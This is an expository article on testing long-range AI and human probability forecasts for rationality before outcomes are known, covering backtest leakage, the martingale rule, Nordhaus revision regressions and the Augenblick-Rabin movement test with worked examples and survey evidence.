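# Testing long-range AI forecasts for rationality before the outcomes are known

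## Why check a forecast before its outcome is known?

A probability forecast is an estimate, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, of how likely an event is to happen by a given date. Meteorologists and economists have long made such forecasts, and in the past few years large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to make them too. The usual way to judge a forecaster is to wait for the outcome and compare it with the forecast. An outcome-free test requires no wait because it uses only the forecasts. It examines how a forecaster changes the probability of one event over the months and whether the probabilities of different events are consistent with each other.

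Checking a forecast early matters most when its outcome is years away. Suppose that in December 2026 an AI system gives a 30% chance that some country without nuclear weapons today will test one by the end of 2035. A defence ministry has to decide now how far to trust that number. Waiting until 2035 would be too late for that decision, and even then a single outcome would give little evidence of whether the forecast was good. If no nuclear test takes place, 30% will look reasonable, but so will 5% and 45%.

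### Scores that need an outcome

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)² over many questions, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a convenient baseline for no skill.

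The square has a purpose. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right disappears only when p equals q, so honesty gives the best expected score. The second term is the uncertainty that remains however honest the forecaster is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so a forecaster can score well just because the questions are easy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 rare events. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and none about the coin tosses scores 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events who cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10.

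Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. To measure calibration, one sorts the forecasts into bins by probability and compares each bin's probability with the share of its events that happened. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others is clearly more useful, but it is worse calibrated on this small sample because one in five front-runners succeeds, not one in ten.

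Both measures contain the outcome y, which may not be known for decades if the forecast is long-range. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters, 13 and then 34 people, about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead: which states would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, whose borders would change. The last forecasts could not be scored until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that error grew with lead time, the time between making a forecast and the date that decides it, and that it grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters on their subject (average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057), but specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. The samples are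 tiny, and a coarse scale pushed 65% of all the answers to zero, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Still, it seems safe to conclude that there is no general discount for lead time that one could apply to a forecast for 2035.

### Old questions leak their answers

A researcher who doesn't want to wait nine years for an outcome can use backtesting, which means giving the system an old question, such as one from 2023, asking for the probability as of that year, and scoring the reply immediately. However, information about the outcome leaks into the forecast in several ways.

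Sometimes a question reveals its own answer when it is used in a later test. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that can tell it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have recorded a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set from 2024.

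Web search is a larger source of leaked answers. Many AI forecasters read the news before they answer, and backtests rely on a date filter to hide anything published after the question's date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 393 past questions through Google's filter. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer, often because the publisher had updated an old article or a sidebar showed recent headlines. They then had a model forecast 93 of the questions with answer-revealing pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it was given clean pages, hardly better than answering 50% every time. The score improved to 0.108 when it was given the strongly leaking pages, which would look like real forecasting skill in a backtest.

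Even with search switched off, a language model may have learned the outcome from its training data, which runs up to some cutoff date. Telling the model to ignore what it learned does not work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between questions whose answers were in the training data and questions whose answers came later. To check whether the later questions were just harder, the team compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

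Asking a model what it remembers is also not a reliable way to decide which questions to throw out. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) quizzed GPT-5 on past American economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Among facts that a simple guess from the previous month's value would get wrong, it picked the right value for 76% but reported knowing only 38%. When the prompt told it to pretend that the date was earlier, the share it reported knowing fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

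### Short questions, and how well AI does on them

That leaves live questions, whose answers can't have leaked because the events haven't happened yet. On these, AI systems have likely caught up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts unresolved questions to AI systems and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction platforms, which tend to call for more judgment than questions about data series, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. The human forecasts are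 somewhat out of date, because the superforecasters last answered in 2024 and the institute relies on statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly has a team of ten professional forecasters compete against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Chance alone would easily produce a lead that small (p = 0.935). The top four individuals in the combined ranking were still human.

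It is unclear how much of this carries over to forecasts about 2035. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years out, but those resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, but its objection holds, because the benchmark began in 2024 and no ten-year question can have resolved yet. There is also some evidence that rankings depend on lead time even over short spans. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of AI forecasts on betting markets, found that some models beat the market at the longer lead times studied but lost to it in the final hours, when market prices reflected breaking news faster.

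Among human forecasters, a link between short-range skill and long-range judgment has been hard to find. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between accuracy on those 38 questions and the risks that participants forecast for the period to 2100. So the most accurate forecasters do not lean towards any one view of the far future. Nobody can know yet whether their views of it are more accurate.

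Forecasting skill can also fail to carry over from one subject to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but notes that both have kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The clean way to find out how skill declines as forecasts look further ahead would be to collect a large set of long-range forecasts made for the purpose. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that each such study would take ten years or more to produce results.

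### A rule that needs no outcome

Before 2035, however, the forecaster can answer the same question again every month. Forecasts of one event made at different times are called fixed-event forecasts. A revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one, and the whole series is a revision path. Monthly forecasts from now to the end of 2035 would give more than a hundred revisions before anyone learned the outcome, and rational revisions follow a rule.

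To derive it, let I₁ stand for the forecaster's information set today, meaning everything the forecaster knows and can use, and I₂ for the information set next month. Today's rational forecast is the expected value of the outcome given today's information:

p₁ = E(y | I₁).

For an event that either happens or does not, this expected value is just the probability. Next month's forecast is p₂ = E(y | I₂). If the forecaster learns things in between and forgets nothing, I₂ contains all of I₁. The law of iterated expectations then applies: average the better-informed expectation over everything that one might learn, and the result is the less-informed expectation. Hence

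E(p₂ | I₁) = E(E(y | I₂) | I₁) = E(y | I₁) = p₁.

Today's probability equals the expected value of next month's probability. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

The nuclear example shows why today's forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts that could replace it. Today's forecast of a nuclear test is 0.30, and next month inspectors will report on a suspect site. There is a 1/4 chance that they find weapons work, which would raise the forecast to 0.60, and a 3/4 chance that they find nothing, which would lower it to 0.20. The average is 1/4 × 0.60 + 3/4 × 0.20 = 0.30. Counting cases gives the same result. In 400 situations like this one, the inspectors find weapons work in 100, of which 60 end in a nuclear test, and find nothing in 300, of which 60 also end in a test. That makes 120 out of 400, or 30%. A forecaster who held these beliefs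 about the inspection but said 0.40 today would expect to lower the forecast by 0.10 on average, and would have no reason to wait for the report before doing so.

The rule allows a forecast to be more likely to fall than to rise, as long as its expected change is zero. In the example, the forecast has a three in four chance of falling by 0.10 and a one in four chance of rising by 0.30, which balance out. A forecast that falls slightly month after month can therefore be rational, provided that there is a small chance of a large enough rise to offset the likely falls.

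One path therefore proves very little, and a tester has to average over many questions. These should not all depend on the same piece of news, since a single war can push two hundred related forecasts up together. Over enough separate questions, the average reveals real mistakes about the world. If inspectors in such cases find weapons work half the time, rather than the quarter of the time the forecasts assumed, the forecasts will move from 0.30 to an average of 0.40, and a tester can see the error years before 2035. On the last day the outcome y replaces the forecast, so the final revision is y minus the last forecast. Calibration is the requirement that this revision also average zero, at every level of the forecast.

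*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the rule into a measurement for language models by regressing each change of belief on the belief before it. A rational forecaster's slope is zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to go higher and low ones lower, so the starting belief alone predicts which way the model will tend to move.

### Three families of test

Tests on revisions take months rather than years. They check the direction of revisions, which nobody should be able to predict from earlier forecasts, and their size, because a rational forecast moves only as much as its uncertainty falls.

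Another group of tests compares forecasts made at different lead times. Someone forecasting eight years ahead knows less than someone forecasting one month ahead. On comparable questions, probabilities should therefore be closer to the general frequency of such events at eight years, and spread out towards 0 and 1 as the date approaches. If an AI system's long-range probabilities are as close to 0 and 1 as its short-range ones, a tester can detect the problem before the outcomes are known.

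The remaining family of checks can be done in a single afternoon, because it compares forecasts of related events made at one moment. For example, the chance of a nuclear test by 2035 cannot be lower than the chance of one by 2030. Similarly, a risk of 1% a year, independent from year to year, comes to 63.4% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Tetlock and colleagues warn that people tend to use shortcuts instead, such as adding the yearly risks (100%) or averaging them (1%). These checks suit distant dates so well that one group has built a benchmark from questions that nobody can score before 2028.

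Each family of tests checks a necessary condition for rationality, but none checks a sufficient one. A forecaster that violates one of these conditions has made a mistake, whatever happens in 2035, but one that satisfies them all may still be useless. For example, a forecaster could never read the news and, every month until 2035, put the probability of the nuclear test at 30% and of its absence at 70%. Its revisions would all be zero, so nothing would predict them, and the two probabilities would add up to one. The tests can show whether a forecaster uses what it knows consistently, but they can miss other things, including how much it knows.

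## Can the next revision be predicted from the last one?

If a forecaster is rational, their next revision can't be predicted from anything they already know, including their previous revision. William Nordhaus (1987) turned this special case of the martingale rule into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency*. He calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Outsiders can rarely check that, because they don't know everything the forecaster knew, but they do know the earlier forecasts. Weak efficiency therefore requires only that past forecasts not help predict revisions. This is a low bar, since no information is easier for forecasters to get than their own past revisions, as Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) point out in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*.

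Write rₜ for this month's revision and rₜ₋₁ for last month's. Since the expected value of rₜ is zero whatever rₜ₋₁ was, the product rₜrₜ₋₁ must also average zero, which means that successive revisions are uncorrelated. To check this, one estimates the regression

rₜ = a + b rₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where eₜ is the part of the revision that the last one does not explain. For a rational forecaster, both the intercept a and the slope b are zero. (The regression in *Martingale Score* is a relative of this one, with the level of the previous belief in place of the previous revision.)

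### What the slope means

Suppose an inspection report raises the right probability of a nuclear test from 0.20 to 0.40. A cautious forecaster closes half of the remaining gap each month, which economists call smoothing, and reports 0.30, then 0.35, then 0.375. The revisions are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, each half the size of the one before. A regression of each revision on the previous one therefore has a slope of 0.5, and anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted the next two.

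The same holds when fresh news arrives every month. Let the forecaster's report be λ times the previous report plus (1 − λ) times the right probability. Subtracting last month's version of this equation from this month's gives

rₜ = λrₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)nₜ,

where nₜ is the change in the right probability, which nobody can predict. The slope is therefore λ, the weight that the forecaster leaves on the old forecast. A reader who knows λ can even undo the smoothing. After a revision of r, the revisions still to come from the same news add up to r(λ + λ² + …) = rλ/(1 − λ). In the example that is 0.10, which takes the first report of 0.30 to the correct 0.40 at once.

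A negative slope means that a revision tends to be followed by one in the opposite direction. Overreaction can cause this. For example, if the right probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30 but the forecaster moves from 0.20 to 0.40 and returns to 0.30 a month later, a revision of +0.20 is followed by one of −0.10. Random noise in the reports also produces a negative slope, which is −0.5 if the revisions are entirely noise.

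A nonzero slope shows that the forecasts could be better, but finding out what went wrong takes further evidence. Economists often infer smoothing or overreaction directly from the sign of the slope, a practice Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011) object to in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*. They model a forecast as the output of a statistical model plus the forecaster's intuition, and show that several different relations between intuition and news lead to the same slope.

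### Smoothing in economic forecasts

Early tests almost always found smoothing. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions made from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and in the consensus, the average of many forecasters' numbers. It found that forecasts were slow to incorporate news. Nordhaus then ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of the tests, compared with the roughly half expected if the forecasts were efficient.

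Revisions to the consensus forecast of American growth in 2009 look predictable from earlier ones. The forecast fell gradually from about 3% in January 2008 to about −3% two years later, close to the actual figure. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, found similar slow declines before recessions in 63 countries. The consensus predicted only 5 of 153 recessions in April of the year before, and still missed 35 in October of the recession year.

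Such cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because An and colleagues picked out the recession years in hindsight. Even rational forecasts fall, on average, in years chosen because they ended badly, and a run of falls looks like smoothing. The regression is a fair test only if it also includes the years that ended well. Testing an AI forecaster only on questions that had resolved "yes" would be the same mistake.

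Later results are more mixed. Franses and colleagues list average slopes of 0.40 and 0.21 for the US Department of Agriculture's forecasts of corn and soybean crops, but −0.41 and −0.23 for a British institute's forecasts of GDP and inflation. They also suspect that many studies understated their standard errors and so rejected efficiency too often.

### Pooling many short paths

A single forecast path is usually too short to show whether one revision predicts the next. If revisions are independent and of similar size, the standard error of the slope is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs of successive revisions. A year of monthly forecasts contains 11 revisions and therefore 10 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.32, so even a slope of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

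Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling the revisions of several events and estimating one slope for all of them. The negative slopes for British GDP and inflation come from this study. By the same rule of thumb, 40 questions followed for a year would give 400 pairs and a standard error of 0.05, enough to detect a slope of about 0.1. But the pooled slope is an average, so a forecaster who smooths forecasts about wars and overreacts on elections could have a pooled slope of zero.

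The 400 pairs also provide less evidence than 400 independent pairs would if one piece of news changes the forecasts on many questions at once. Bakhshi and colleagues faced this problem with forecasts of British inflation at seven different dates, taken from a survey of about 70 fund managers. When the pound falls, a forecaster raises the inflation forecasts for this year and next year together, so the two revisions are not independent evidence. The pooled slope on the last revision was only −0.06. A joint test of the intercept and the slopes rejected rationality with ordinary standard errors (p < 0.01), but not with standard errors that allowed for shared news (p = 0.17). AI forecasts on related questions need the same correction.

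The test does not need a separate intercept for each question, because rational revisions average zero over any set of questions chosen in advance. On short paths, separate intercepts bias the slope downwards by roughly one divided by the number of pairs per path. With ten pairs the bias is about −0.1, which would look like mild overreaction.

### When most revisions are zero

Forecasters often leave a forecast unchanged, and a monthly forecast of something in 2035 may not move for half a year. Lahiri and Zhao (2020), in *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, studied how unchanged forecasts affect the test. They used monthly forecasts of American GDP growth, inflation and unemployment that 72 professionals gave to the Blue Chip survey between 1985 and 2020. Overall, 37% of the GDP revisions were zero, and at short lead times the share was up to 80%.

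A zero revision may mean that the forecaster wasn't paying attention, or that the news was too small to show after rounding, since the survey takes answers to the nearest 0.1 point. Lahiri and Zhao therefore estimated a second model that treats each zero as a small revision of unknown size. The results barely changed, with a slope for GDP of −0.025 instead of −0.024. Dropping the zeros had a larger effect, moving the slope for unemployment from −0.107 to −0.222. But the forecasts that had just changed were no more accurate than the whole set, so it seems best to leave the zeros in.

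The slopes for all three variables were negative and statistically significant, so overreaction was widespread, but it was very small. Even with the steepest slope, −0.107, the last revision predicts only about 1% of the variance of the next one (the square of the slope, if successive revisions vary equally). Overreaction also didn't appear at every lead time. GDP forecasts made 9 to 15 months before the end of the target year had positive slopes.

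### Why averages look sluggish

When Lahiri and Zhao averaged the same forecasters' forecasts before running the regression, the slopes changed sign and became large. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, made the same comparison with 188,639 forecasts of GDP growth, using revisions over three months instead of one. Individual forecasters also smoothed their forecasts, but the average forecast showed twice as much smoothing.

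| Forecasts | Slope for individuals | Slope for their average |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth (Lahiri and Zhao) | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| US inflation (Lahiri and Zhao) | −0.06 | 0.61 |
| US unemployment (Lahiri and Zhao) | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| GDP growth, 36 countries, shortest lead time (Dovern and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

An example with two AI agents shows how this can happen. Both start at 0.20, read different documents, and find evidence that raises their forecasts to 0.40. A month later, each reads the other's documents. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, each multiplies the odds by 8/3. The first takes the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, and the second takes them to 16:9, a probability of 0.64. Each agent gave the right probability for what it had read, but their average rose by 0.20 and then by another 0.24, as it might have if they had been slow to update. Neither agent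 could have predicted the second rise, because neither knew whether the other had found evidence for or against the outcome. Only someone who saw both forecasts rise could have predicted it.

An average of forecasts gives too much weight to old information that everybody shares and too little to new information that only some forecasters hold. Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, found this pattern in growth forecasts for many countries and could not attribute it to irrational individuals. A simple adjustment reduced the errors of the consensus by 5%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that a plain average of different calibrated forecasts, with fixed weights, never uses their information efficiently.

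Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, reached a similar result with a test that does need outcomes. They tested whether a forecast's last revision predicted its eventual error. This is closely related to predicting the next revision, because the error of today's forecast is the sum of all the revisions still to come. Forecasts in American and international surveys were slow to adjust, which they attributed to imperfect information rather than irrationality. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the test to 22 series of forecasts, both averaged and one forecaster at a time. The consensus underreacted in 17 of the 22, while individuals overreacted in 14. For nominal GDP, the slope was 0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals. They suggest that each forecaster overreacts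 to the news he or she has seen, by about 50% on average, but doesn't react at all to news that only others have seen.

Researchers still disagree about whether individual professionals overreact. Dovern and colleagues found smoothing, and so did Fuhrer, who studied individual answers to the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, one of the two surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used. There is stronger evidence that averaging makes forecasts more sluggish. Dovern and colleagues estimated slopes separately for 31 countries, and in 29 of them the average forecast was more sluggish than the individual forecasts.

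### What this means for averaged AI forecasts

Many AI forecasts are averages, and the meaning of a positive slope depends on whether the averaged forecasts used the same information. If a developer asks one model the same question twenty times with the same documents, the answers differ only by chance. Averaging removes that noise, so a positive slope means that the model itself updates too slowly. If twenty agents search the web separately, they may find different information, and averaging their forecasts can produce a positive slope even if each agent updates correctly. The developer then has to test each agent's own series of forecasts to find out whether the agents update too slowly.

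If only the average forecast is on record, a partial remedy is to predict the next revision from an earlier one instead of the last. Isiklar (2004), in *On aggregation bias in fixed-event forecast efficiency tests*, advises against using the last revision of a consensus for this purpose. The remedy works in the two-agent example because the agents have caught up with each other after one month, so no adjustment carries over into the month after that.

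Still, the user of such a system gets the average forecast, and if its revisions are predictable, for whatever reason, that forecast could be more accurate. The developer could let the agents exchange evidence before they answer, or move the average further in the direction of its last revision. The developer should estimate the size of that adjustment on one set of questions and test it on another, because Taipliadis (2025) found that revisions predict forecasters' errors only weakly outside the sample used to estimate the relation.

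A correction that improves forecasts for next year may make forecasts for 2035 worse. Most of the evidence so far concerns events less than two years away. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, compared revisions with later errors in consensus forecasts for 89 countries, up to ten years ahead. Forecasters revised too little at lead times of a year or less, and too much at two years or more. The overreaction was more than twice as strong at six to ten years as at five. This overreaction is more striking because consensus forecasts are averages, and averaging tends to make forecasts look slow to change. If a system smooths its forecasts on short-range questions, exaggerating its revisions for 2035 to compensate might make an existing overreaction worse. It would be safer to estimate the slope on the long-range questions themselves, which is possible because the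 Nordhaus regression needs no outcomes.

### Good reasons to fail the test

Some forecasters may report something other than what they believe. An economist who told clients 20% last month and now believes 40% may worry that a sudden jump will look incompetent, and so raise the forecast in steps. Nordhaus and Durlauf thought their data fitted such a dislike of large, rapid changes. An and colleagues mention another possible motive, which is that wrongly predicting a recession may hurt a forecaster's reputation more than correctly predicting one would help it. However, they found that forecasters miss strong booms in much the same way, which they thought suggested a lack of information more than a lack of incentives.

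Forecasters may also want to stand out. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that professionals overreact to private information and underreact to public information. They did not find this pattern in forecasts made without strategic incentives. If they are right, some of what looks like faulty reasoning is a response to survey incentives.

Unequal costs of error are another reason, and Clements examined how they can separate rationality from weak efficiency. Suppose that a ministry minds a missed nuclear test three times as much as a false alarm, so the forecaster's penalty is 3(1 − p)² if the test happens and p² if it does not. For a true probability q, the report with the lowest expected penalty is

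p = 3q/(1 + 2q).

At q = 0.25, the best report is 0.50. If next month's news is equally likely to rule out a test or raise q to 0.50, the next report will be either 0 or 0.75, which averages 0.375. The forecaster is rational but still expects to lower the report by 0.125.

When forecasters treat a missed warning as worse than a false alarm, the effect appears mainly in the regression's intercept, as a steady downward drift. This probably doesn't explain much of the economists' behaviour, because treating errors in one direction as worse should also make forecasts too high or too low on average, and Bordalo and colleagues found little sign of that outside interest rates. A ministry can avoid the problem by asking for the plain probability and deciding for itself how bad a missed warning would be.

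## Does the forecast move as much as its uncertainty falls?

Suppose an AI system's forecast of a nuclear test swings between 0.20 and 0.60 for three years and ends where it began. Each swing implies that the system learned something important, yet it ends up no more certain than at the start. The Nordhaus regression can miss this if the swings are irregular enough. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test for such cases. The test uses the fact that a rational forecaster whose probabilities move a lot must, on average, also become more certain.

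### Two quantities with the same average

Movement is the sum of the squared revisions along a path. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is also the expected Brier score if p is right. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.50 and is zero when p is 0 or 1. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty of the first forecast minus that of the last. It is negative if the forecast ends closer to 0.50 than it began.

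For a rational forecaster, movement and uncertainty reduction have the same expected value. To prove this, take a single revision from p₁ to p₂ and subtract the uncertainty reduction from the movement:

(p₂ − p₁)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) − p₂(1 − p₂)]
= p₂² − 2p₁p₂ + p₁² − p₁ + p₁² + p₂ − p₂²
= p₂ − p₁ − 2p₁p₂ + 2p₁²
= (1 − 2p₁)(p₂ − p₁).

The forecaster already knows the factor 1 − 2p₁ when stating p₁. By the martingale rule, the expected value of the revision p₂ − p₁ is zero, so the expected value of the product is zero too. Adding up all the revisions on a path gives

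movement − uncertainty reduction = Σ (1 − 2pₜ)(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ),

and since every term on the right has an expected value of zero, so does the sum.

In the inspection example, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. From 0.30, the forecast has a 1/4 chance of rising to 0.60, which is a movement of 0.09 and raises uncertainty from 0.21 to 0.24. It has a 3/4 chance of falling to 0.20, which is a movement of 0.01 and lowers uncertainty to 0.16. Expected movement is 1/4 × 0.09 + 3/4 × 0.01 = 0.03, and expected uncertainty reduction is 1/4 × (−0.03) + 3/4 × 0.05 = 0.03.

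The proof doesn't use the outcome. Because the equality holds for each revision separately, it also holds for any stretch of a path, including one that stops years before the event. A tester can follow forecasts for 2035 from January 2027 to December 2028 and compare movement with the fall in uncertainty over those two years alone. The equality also holds when the record has gaps, so the forecaster can answer every week or every other month. If the path runs until the outcome, its final uncertainty is zero, and expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start. A forecast that begins at 0.30 should therefore have a total movement of 0.21 on average, whatever kind of news arrives.

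The factor 1 − 2p in the formula is positive when the forecast p is below 0.50 and negative when it is above, so movement exceeds uncertainty reduction when forecasts tend to drift towards 0.50 and falls short when they tend to drift away from it. The regression in *Martingale Score* tests for much the same drift. At exactly 0.50 the factor is zero, so the test can't detect any error in a revision that starts there, and a forecaster who always went from 0.50 to 0.75 would pass.

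### Why one path proves little

Suppose a forecast goes from 0.20 to 0.30, back to 0.20, up to 0.30 again and back to 0.20. Each of the four revisions contributes 0.10² = 0.01, so movement is 0.04, but uncertainty starts and ends at 0.16, so the reduction is zero. Another forecast falls from 0.20 to 0.15, then to 0.10, then to 0.05. Its movement is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075, and its uncertainty falls from 0.16 to 0.0475, a reduction of 0.1125.

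The up-and-down forecast looks too jumpy and the falling one too sluggish, but both could be rational. Suppose that whenever the forecast is at 0.20, the next report either raises it to 0.30 or rules out a nuclear test, and that whenever it is at 0.30, the next report either lowers it to 0.20 or confirms that a test has taken place. For the forecast to be a martingale, the chance of going from 0.20 to 0.30 must be 2/3 and the chance of going back must be 7/8. A rational forecaster would then produce the up-and-down path with probability (2/3 × 7/8)², or 34%.

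The falling path is rational if each quiet month lowers the forecast a little and a nuclear test would send it to 1. A rational forecaster then has an 84% chance of following exactly the path 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05. In the other 16% of cases, the forecast jumps to 1, which adds between 0.64 and 0.81 to the movement. Averaged over all cases, movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.12.

A single path gives grounds to reject rationality only if its movement is extreme. Movement is never negative, and for a rational forecast that starts at 0.50, expected movement is at most 0.25. Movement therefore can't exceed 5 more than 5% of the time, because that alone would push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this limit to 2.69, which a forecast would pass after 17 swings of 40 percentage points. There is no corresponding limit for too little movement, since a rational forecast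 can, with high probability, move towards certainty in tiny steps.

### From many paths to a test statistic

With many paths, the test compares average movement with average uncertainty reduction. For every revision, one subtracts uncertainty reduction from movement, then divides the mean difference by its standard error. A result beyond about ±2 is unlikely for a rational forecaster. The ratio of total movement to total uncertainty reduction shows the size of the problem more clearly. A ratio of 1.2 means that the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, given how much uncertainty fell.

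Whether there is enough data depends on the size of the revisions as well as their number. A thousand revisions of a tenth of a percentage point may all come from quiet months and include none of the rare jumps that would balance them. Augenblick and Rabin used simulations to derive a rule of thumb that total movement should be at least 3. Revisions of 5 percentage points contribute 0.0025 each, so 1,200 of them would be enough, for example from a year of monthly revisions on 100 questions. If the typical revision is only 2 points, the tester needs 7,500. As with the Nordhaus regression, the standard error also has to allow for news that moves many forecasts at once.

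The movement test can be much more sensitive than a regression of each revision on the last. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 paths by forecasters who gave each new piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight. The movement test detected the error in 63% of the sets, and the regression in 14%. But the regression would probably be better at detecting a forecaster who overreacts and corrects the mistake a month later, so both tests are worth running.

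### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

In the 2019 working-paper version of their article, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large data sets.

| Source of forecasts | Revisions | Events | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that forecasts baseball games play by play, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
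| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during matches, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers are the closest match to an AI system that answers questions about world affairs. Their forecasts moved 20% too much, and chance is very unlikely to explain this (p < 0.001). Random error in their answers could also inflate movement. But to explain the whole excess, the error in forecasts near 50% would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Excess movement was also a stable trait, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year among volunteers who made more forecasts than average.

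The ratio of 1.20 includes the outcomes, which Augenblick and Rabin added as the last forecast on each path. Without them, the ratio was 1.32. The excess was smaller, at 0.0098 per revision instead of 0.0137, but the average uncertainty reduction fell by more than half because the final step to certainty was missing. A ratio calculated without outcomes is therefore not comparable to one that includes them.

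The baseball algorithm's probabilities moved about 7% too little, possibly because it relied on up to ten years of past games and baseball had changed in that time. If late leads had become safer, its probabilities would start too close to 0.50 and drift predictably away from it. Betfair's prices came close to passing. Their ratio fell from 1.05 to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades, which seemed to add noise.

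### Which mistakes raise the ratio and which lower it

A forecaster can give the wrong weight either to new evidence or to what they believed before it arrived. Too much weight on new evidence is overreaction, and too little is underreaction. Too little weight on the earlier belief is base-rate neglect. Augenblick and Rabin treat too much weight on it as a form of confirmation bias, because the forecaster in effect counts the old belief as fresh support for itself. In their model, the odds after a report are

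(earlier odds)^α × (strength of the report)^β,

where the strength of the report is how many times likelier it is if the event will happen than if it won't. Rational updating means that α and β are both 1.

If the forecast is 0.20 and a report is right 80% of the time, the report has a 32% chance of favouring the event. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how forecasters with each bias would respond, using a weight of 2 or 1/2 where the right weight is 1. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

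| Forecaster | After a report against | After a report in favour | Average next forecast | Expected movement minus reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.29 | +0.053 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.27 | +0.040 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.075 |
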